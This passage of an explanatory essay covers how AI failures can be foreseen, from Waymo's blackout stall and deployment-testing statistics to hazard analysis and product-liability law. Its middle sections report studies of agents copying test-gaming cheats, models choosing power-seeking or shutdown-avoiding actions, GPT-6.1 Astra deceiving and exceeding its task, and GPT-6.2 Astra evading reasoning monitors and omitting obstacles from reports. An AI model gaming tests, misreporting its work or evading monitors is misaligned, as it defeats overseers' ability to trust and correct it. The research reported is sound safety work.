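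The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. The county transport authority (SFCTA)'s summary of the hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, adds that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

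A simple queue shows how cars can run for hours without trouble and then get stuck at the same time. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all of them are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, no car waits long, but at 150 the queue grows by ten every minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. Staffing for average demand is enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

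A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But it may also block other cars, which then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff handle each car separately.

A car tested on its own would have stopped at the dark signal, asked for confirmation, received a prompt answer and driven on. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early on, when it had fewer cars, and the rule had also worked in smaller outages.

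Even so, Waymo could have foreseen this failure, including its mechanism, with arithmetic. It knew how many cars and assistants it had, and it could have estimated how many requests a citywide blackout would produce. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, but having the cars wait in the road for an answer was also a design choice, which was reasonable only as long as answers came quickly.

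Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, and can now tell its cars when a whole region has lost power. Both measures apply only to blackouts, but a flood or an earthquake could fill the same queue of requests. At the hearing, Waymo would not say how many remote workers it has for each car on the road, so outsiders can't judge how large a surge it could now handle.

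### Cheating that spreads between agents

Waymo's cars affected one another through a shared queue and streets. Agents that write software often read each other's work directly, so one agent's output becomes part of another's operating data. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating can spread this way.

The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The tasks were ImpossibleBench puzzles, each with one faulty test that correct code always fails, and the instructions again forbade cheating. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

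Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 and gave them a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, which successful cheats did and honest code did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

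Many teams started cheating without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty file and without the sentence.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Agents then saw these cheats in the file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated.

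Vaid offers two compatible explanations. An "accepted" label tells other agents that the cheat is allowed, and the cheat itself shows them how to do it, because it is the only code in the file that passes the faulty test. A reviewer who rejects the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code where other agents can read it. Deleting rejected cheats from the file might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

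Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% cheated despite the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on one puzzle rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second puzzle, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

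How often agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

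These results show that testing an agent alone can be misleading. A developer who gave gpt-5.6-luna the ordinary puzzles would have measured a 7% cheating rate and had no reason to expect 94%. Like the earlier ImpossibleBench results, these rates do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Finding the higher figure did not require a live team, though. In several of the experiments, Vaid tested agents one at a time, using a prepared file that contained a cheat from an earlier run. Any developer could do this with few resources, if they thought to include other agents' work in the test data. But a prepared file doesn't respond to the agent's actions, so the test would not reveal agents coordinating with one another, as agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

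## How much can testing before release reveal?

Even a developer who gives an agent realistic files and realistic people or agents to interact with can run only a limited number of tests. A model that passes 10,000 tests before release may run a million times on its first day in use, so a failure too rare to appear in the tests can still happen many times that day.

### What a clean test record proves

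If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million runs a day, that allows about 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure.

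By the same arithmetic, testing before release is likely to reveal common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and made serious attempts to evade monitoring about as often. A developer who runs 150 realistic sessions has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 2% of sessions.

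Failures as rare as road deaths take much more testing to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

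Showing that the cars are better takes much longer, because the developer has to distinguish a real difference from chance. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 deaths, chance typically moves the count by about 10. A fleet that is 20% safer would have about 20 fewer deaths, twice that variation, so a reasonably convincing comparison needs about 9 billion miles. Showing a 5% improvement would take 16 times that distance. Kalra and Paddock's estimates of the miles required range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions, and they concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

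Crashes of all kinds are much more frequent than deaths, so estimating their rate takes less driving. A member of a system safety mailing list read a figure of 1 million miles for crashes off the RAND graph. Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that this figure held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced.

His condition also applies to the figure of 300 failures a day. Suppose 1% of an agent's real runs involve a situation missing from the tests, such as an expired password, and the agent does harm in half of them. A million runs would then produce 5,000 failures, however many tests the agent has passed. Repeating similar tests can also mislead. If 10,000 tests consist of 200 variations on each of 50 scenarios, and the scenario largely decides the outcome, the developer has closer to 50 independent tests. The upper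 bound on the failure rate is then 6%.

If tests find no failures of a certain kind, developers can therefore estimate an upper limit on how often such failures will happen, provided that the tests would have detected them and resemble real use.

### Models that pass the same tests

Developers retrain their agents often, and a good test result for one version may not hold for the next because the training procedure may be underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this term for a procedure that can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use.

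Some experiments compared models that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as a network's starting weights. Image classifiers with nearly the same score on ordinary test pictures got noticeably different scores on distorted ones. Models that detect eye disease also performed differently on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

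They also use an epidemic to show how this can happen. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the infection rate minus the recovery rate. One model might assume that each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and that 10% of the infected recover daily, while another assumes 0.5 and 30%. Both predict growth of about 20% a day, so both fit the first weeks of data perfectly. But under the standard equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first model and 9% in the second, because the peak depends on the ratio of the two rates and early data determine only their difference.

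An agent's tests can leave the same kind of gap. One version of a coding agent might learn to ask before deleting anything, while another learns to leave alone any folder called "production". If all the valuable data in the tests are in folders with that name, both versions get full marks. But at a company that calls its live folder "main", the second version could delete valuable data without asking.

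The developer can add stress tests, which deliberately change some feature of the usual cases. These tests help a great deal once somebody has thought of the feature to change. In this example the feature is folder names, and anyone who thought to change them would already have foreseen most of the mechanism.

### What undecidability rules out

Reading a program instead of running it also has limits. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the halting problem to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

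The proof is short when the property is "will delete a file". Suppose a perfect checker for this property existed. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P inside a simulation, where P cannot touch real files, and then deletes one real file. Q deletes a file exactly when P eventually stops, so applying the checker to Q would reveal whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

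Like the halting problem, the theorem does not rule out checkers that work on many programs or proofs about a particular one. Engineers can also make the question easy to answer. If an operating system refuses every delete command from a certain account, no program confined to that account can delete a file, whatever its code.

The theorem mostly doesn't apply to language models. A typical model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, the unit of text it reads and writes, and the deployer can cap the number of tokens so that every run ends. The practical obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Developers can test only a sample, which may miss the rare inputs that cause failures.

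### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An ordinary test records only whether a model misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close it came, and use this to predict behaviour across far more queries than they test.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query sent 100 times can produce 99 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, by calculating its probability directly from the model. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

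*Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) roughly follows a power law in *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the factor is 2. The top query in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the top query in 100 has 10⁻⁴, and the top query in 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent halves each time. If this pattern continues, the top query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹, and the top query in 100,000 will have 10⁻⁰·⁵, which is almost a third. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found nothing much above 1% would therefore have good reason to expect that, among 100,000, at least one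 would produce the behaviour routinely.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The average error across various sample sizes was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large, although most of the probabilities were tiny. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries and not just the top ten.

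Their other experiment is closer to planning. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model, and asked the model to choose between two actions in situations that could lead it to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose such an action under the worst prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had raised that probability above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. A model's choice between two written options is also easier to predict than an agent's actions over a hundred steps.

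A model can also be risky when no single query is especially likely to produce bad behaviour. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a certain behaviour, that behaviour will almost certainly occur, about ten times on average. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this total risk.

The forecasting method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and its largest forecasts cover about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Someone also has to define a behaviour before its probability can be measured, so the method predicts how often a known category of failure will occur. Reading the worst queries may suggest why the failure happens, but the forecast does not explain it.

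### Replaying real usage

A developer with an older model already in use can take test cases from records of that model's use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI, as they describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they graded real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

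The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the outcomes. In 13 cases, a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while testing with prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave predicted 7.

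Replay compared less favorably with a simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the true rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, replay was closer in 8, but a developer cannot know which categories those are until after release.

Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their replay software and the software that ran ChatGPT. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

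Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal a failure nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later showed that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. The audit would have revealed the mechanism as well as the category, because the transcripts show what the model did with its browser. However, this is only one behaviour, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

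Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues had a model sort complete records into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

Planning agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their commands need something to act on. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the record of the original task, the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model then compared pairs of real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5%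 of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulating model had none of these resources.

A convincing imitation of a system can still get a crucial fact wrong. A model imitating Railway's system might well have required confirmation before deleting PocketOS's storage, since even Railway's chief executive was surprised that the real system did not.

Replay also puts the new agent in situations that the old one reached. This could mislead because, as Ross and Bagnell pointed out about imitation learning, an agent's own actions affect which situations it meets later. Simulating several turns of a conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts for ChatGPT, but mistakes have more time to accumulate in a long coding task. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on old conversations when a model gains new abilities. Replay can also miss rare disasters. A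 failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Evaluators outside the company cannot see its private records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. That is accurate enough to show outsiders roughly which failures are common in a chatbot. Nobody has shown that public data work as well for agents.

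OpenAI has since replayed agents' work before a release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that model, describes forecasts based on employees' coding tasks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed about half as many signs of more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was far larger on a test that OpenAI modelled on its agents' earlier attack on Hugging Face. According to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone who looked only at that test would have overestimated how much the agent's behaviour had improved in ordinary work.

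### Hazard analysis of an agent that deletes files

Sampling and replay work only if the agent misbehaves while somebody is watching. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works backwards, so a developer can do it before the agent exists. Nancy Leveson based her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on her view of accidents as failures of control.

Suppose a law firm lets an agent delete files to keep its shared drive from filling up. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the conditions that could lead to those losses. The worst loss here is a client's records, and the hazard is that a file the firm needs has no recoverable copy. A full drive is also a hazard, because lawyers could not save new documents.

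Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The office manager instructs the agent, and the agent sends delete commands to the drive. The drive returns each file's name, size and last-opened date. A separate program copies closed cases to an archive.

The analyst then takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard, using four standard prompts. For the delete command, the answers might be:

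| Prompt | Possible hazard | Limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command when it should | The drive fills up during a trial | An alert to staff when the drive is 90% full |
| The agent gives the command when it should not | The only copy of a disputed contract disappears | A 60-day period in which staff can restore deleted files |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | A closed case disappears before the archive copy is complete | The drive refuses the deletion until the archive confirms the copy |
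| The agent stops too soon or carries on too long | Deletion continues after the drive has enough space | A daily cap on deletions |

Finally, the analyst works out what mechanisms could lead to each of these, without waiting for a failure. The agent might delete the contract because it looks abandoned, since lawyers read it in a preview window that does not update its last-opened date. The office manager might have mentioned the dispute in a conversation that the agent's software has since shortened. Or the agent might choose the right file name on the wrong drive.

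STPA gives no probabilities, so an analyst with 50 such scenarios needs another way to decide which to address first. Its results also depend on what the analyst knows. An analyst who knew only what PocketOS knew about its token would have left the destructive command off the diagram.

Coding agents generally have this problem. "Run a command" is a single permission, but it covers nearly everything a computer can do, so four prompts are not much help with it. The method works best after the deployer has cut the agent's permissions down to a list short enough for someone to go through.

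### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and willing to do more than somebody had asked without checking back.

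The timing mattered because the company expected this model to need less supervision, and an agent that oversteps its instructions does more damage when nobody is checking its steps. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model's main improvement was supposed to be handling tasks without human help.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the decision a delay, but the next Astra model OpenAI released, in November, was GPT-6.2. Jackson (2026) approves of the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private company made it alone.

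OpenAI's tests let it foresee a category of failure, in which an agent misleads people and exceeds its task. The tests could not have identified the password the agent would find or the company whose files it would delete, but OpenAI did not need those details to hold the model back. Because it did so, nobody can compare the prediction with what happened in general use, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

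If a model can often detect that it is being tested and misbehaves anyway, it will probably misbehave in use as well. Good behaviour in a test that the model detects is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But the more often a model recognises tests, the less reliably its scores predict how it behaves at work.

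## When does the law treat a harm as foreseeable?

In many lawsuits, foreseeing only a general kind of failure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would be enough to make a developer liable. Whether it is enough in a given case depends on the type of claim, the state or country, and how broadly the court describes what went wrong. Solicitors Journal found no court ruling directly on harm caused by an AI agent, so lawyers must argue from older cases about lamps, furnaces and farm animals.

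### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists what an injured person must prove in a US state court: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a factual link between the breach and the injury, a close enough link (called proximate cause), and the injury itself. Foreseeability affects duty, breach and proximate cause.

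A judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall, and the explosion injured a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. A dissenting judge thought foreseeability belonged under proximate cause, where a jury would weigh it.

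American courts still disagree about when to treat a harm as foreseeable. Most states consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped doing so. Abungu relies on a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the plaintiff's particular injury or risk. Others ask whether the injury belongs to a class of risk that the defendant created, and a handful consider only the general range of risk. The difference could decide a case against an AI developer, because a claim that fails on duty never reaches a jury.

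The jury then decides whether the defendant breached the duty by weighing the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the precautions available. The federal judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a defendant is careless if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If one in a million of Calo's adaptive hybrids will poison a household by running its engine at night, and the loss is $40 million, the expected loss is $40 a car, so leaving out a $5 automatic shut-off would be careless.

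The shut-off also protects drivers who forget to turn off the engine. If they cause another five such accidents per million cars, the expected loss rises to $240 a car. For this purpose, *P* should cover every accident the precaution would prevent, not only those the software causes.

A very small risk can also require a precaution. In 1966, in the second of two cases about the *Wagon Mound*, a ship that leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, the Privy Council held that the ship's engineer should have guarded against a slight risk of a serious fire. A developer therefore cannot ignore a failure just because it happens only once in a million runs, especially if it is cheap to prevent.

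Proximate cause limits how far responsibility extends. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general nature as the risk that made the conduct careless. Courts can interpret this test broadly. Abungu cites a New York case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

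Abungu also imagines a home agent that turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The resident's lawyer would argue that anyone could foresee a fire from software that controls a stove. The developer's lawyer would reply that nobody could foresee why this agent, with these sensor readings, would turn on an empty stove at night. Both can be right, because the resident's lawyer is describing a category of failure and the developer's lawyer is describing a mechanism. Courts have no general rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

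US courts might never consider whether many of the losses in earlier sections were foreseeable, because they usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. A business like PocketOS would probably have to rely on its contracts or persuade a court that deleted data count as damaged property. Foreseeability matters most in cases of physical injury.

### The lamp, the rat and the furnace

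The leading British authority on unusual accidents is the House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). One November evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp inside to explore. The younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole, where paraffin vapour escaped and exploded. Flames shot up about thirty feet, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

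The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode in this way. All five judges in the House of Lords ruled in his favor. They reasoned that anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, and that an explosion was only another way for that to happen. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had caused harm in an unpredictable way. He added that the Post Office was liable even though the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

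An American court had reached a similar result in 1949, in a case that Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* describes. William Daniels, a teenage machinist, was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in an eight-by-ten-foot room, near a gas heater with an open flame. A rat with petrol-soaked fur ran out from under the machine and got too close to the flame. The explosion killed Daniels. His employer, United Novelty, argued that it could not have foreseen the rat. Mississippi's Supreme Court held that the negligence was in having petrol near an open flame, and that what brought them together was incidental.

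The employer also said that it had repeatedly told its staff not to use petrol, but there was no evidence that it had told Daniels. The court took the warnings as a sign that the company expected people to use petrol anyway. The duty to make safety rules included a duty to enforce them reasonably. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's written instructions. A developer that tells its agent never to delete production data has shown that it foresaw such deletions, and a court could ask what else it did to prevent them.

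*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1963, the same year as the Edinburgh ruling, is the case that helps defendants most. An English factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C. A workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come to deliver a message.

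Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years without anyone realising the danger. Later experiments showed that above about 500°C the material gives off water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out. Doughty's lawyer argued that splashes were a known danger, so the eruption was just another way for hot liquid to burn someone. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a splash could reach only about a foot and Doughty's burns came from a chemical change under the surface, not from a splash.

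The distinction from the Edinburgh case is not entirely convincing, because "burns from the liquid in the bath" is no vaguer than "burns from a paraffin lamp". The case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd* records that in 2004 the Privy Council doubted the decision. But the cases do differ, because everyone knew that paraffin burns, whereas nobody in the trade knew that the cover could make the bath erupt.

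The trial judge had favoured Doughty on broader grounds. Since everyone knew that some substances would explode in the bath, he thought the company had to take every possible precaution against dropping in anything that might. On appeal, Lord Justice Diplock objected that this would make the company liable however carefully it had checked what went in. Someone could similarly argue that AI developers should answer for every unknown input that makes their agents do harm, because they know such inputs exist. Diplock's objection applies here too, because this would be strict liability, or responsibility without proof of fault.

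### The mink at Preston Mill

Calo cites the Washington Supreme Court's *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954) to support the claim that even strict liability requires a foreseeable category of harm. A logging company blasted a road through a hillside about two and a quarter miles from a mink ranch. The noise and vibration frightened the mother mink, and many killed their young. The court held that the company did not have to pay.

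The opinion gives a different reason from the one Calo draws from it. After 35 or 40 young mink had died, the ranch manager told the company what was happening, and the company reduced the charges from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14. The trial court awarded $1,953.68 for only the losses after that conversation, when the company already knew what its blasting might do.

The Washington Supreme Court still reversed the award, because strict liability covers only the risks that make an activity unusually dangerous, which for blasting are flying debris, shaking ground and shock waves. The court blamed this loss on "the exceedingly nervous disposition of mink", and held that moderate noise from distant blasting was an ordinary part of life in the area. It left open whether a plaintiff could recover for such losses on other grounds, such as trespass. Courts elsewhere had allowed negligence claims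 when blasting frightened a horse that then hurt somebody.

The case therefore limits strict liability to the kinds of harm that justify imposing it, so a defendant can avoid liability even for a harm it foresaw. The case gives little support to a defendant that claims it did not foresee the harm.

### Calo's hybrid car in court

These cases give both sides something to use in the lawsuit that Calo imagines over the garage poisoning.

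The family's lawyers would first cite the lamp case to argue that a petrol engine in a garage is a known source of danger, and that the software only led it to cause a familiar kind of poisoning in an unexpected way. The Mississippi case supports this argument, because whatever started the engine can be treated as incidental, as the rat was. The designers had also programmed the car to follow the rules of the road and stay within its passengers' expectations, so they evidently knew that its experiments needed limits.

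The manufacturer would rely on the furnace. It could argue that the known danger was a forgetful driver, and that a car starting its own engine was a new and separate cause. It could also argue that starting an engine automatically is not careless in itself, since hybrids do it routinely. In a state where judges examine the particular injury when deciding whether there was a duty, a judge might accept these arguments and dismiss the claim before a jury heard it.

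But the comparison with the furnace is weak. Nobody in the trade knew that the cover could cause an eruption, whereas government statistics documented the dangers of exhaust in a garage. The designers could have identified the risk without new science by asking when their software might run the engine. The cases would be more alike if the charging pattern released a poison from a battery coating that every expert believed to be harmless. That kind of harm would be new, and the manufacturer would probably win a negligence case.

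Under strict liability, a court following the mink decision would have to say what makes the car unusually dangerous. Poisoning would be covered if the danger is that software may experiment with a petrol engine, but not if the danger is that a driverless car might crash. The manufacturer could not argue that the victim was unusually sensitive, because carbon monoxide kills ordinary people.

The family has the better case in negligence if it can show that leaving out a shut-off was careless. Calo's "genuinely unforeseeable" category depends on a description that the House of Lords would probably have found too narrow.

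### Defective products in American law

The family could also sue over the product itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The family would therefore have to propose a better design, such as a shut-off that the car's software cannot override.

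Courts often call product liability strict, but this test resembles negligence, and the parties can argue about how to describe the foreseeable risk just as they would when disputing breach in a negligence case. Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which depends less on what the designer could predict. An ordinary consumer wouldn't expect a parked car to start itself and fill the house with gas, so the family would have a strong claim under that test.

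It's harder to say what a consumer expects of a coding agent. Someone who gives one access to a live database may expect it not to erase everything, but the developer could point to its own warnings and to well-known accidents as reasons to expect otherwise. It's also not fully settled whether such an agent is a product, though Abungu writes that American courts and policymakers seem increasingly open to treating AI systems as products.

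### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law has moved further from foreseeability. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, a claimant must show that the product was defective and caused damage, but doesn't have to prove fault.

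Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Calo's hybrid fits that description almost exactly, so its manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the car had learned the plan after it left the factory.

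Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This means the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the manufacturer itself knew, and it includes knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that keeps updating an agent therefore has to keep up with research after release.

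An English case under the previous directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests another limit. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test to show which bags did. The judge still rejected the defence because experts knew that this kind of defect existed.

A developer that has measured how often its agent fails is in much the same position. It knows that some runs will go wrong, but not which ones. The English ruling does not bind EU courts, but if they follow its reasoning, the defence will rarely protect a developer from liability for a type of failure already documented in public, such as coding agents deleting databases. A defendant would have a better chance with a failure that was absent from all accessible research, like the eruption in the furnace.

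Even then, the defence is in tension with the sentence about unexpected behaviour. A manufacturer might prove that nobody could have discovered a learned behaviour in advance, and the claimant would reply that the manufacturer chose to sell a product that could develop it. A court could not ignore the defence, because it is in the binding text and the sentence only guides how that text is interpreted. But the court could find that the defect was the lack of limits on what the car might learn, which engineers could have discovered before the car was sold.

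When technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, a court can also presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. This could matter a great deal for agents whose behaviour their developers can't fully explain.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property. It also covers lost data, but only if the owner did not use the data for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim. PocketOS therefore could not have claimed compensation under it for its lost booking records.

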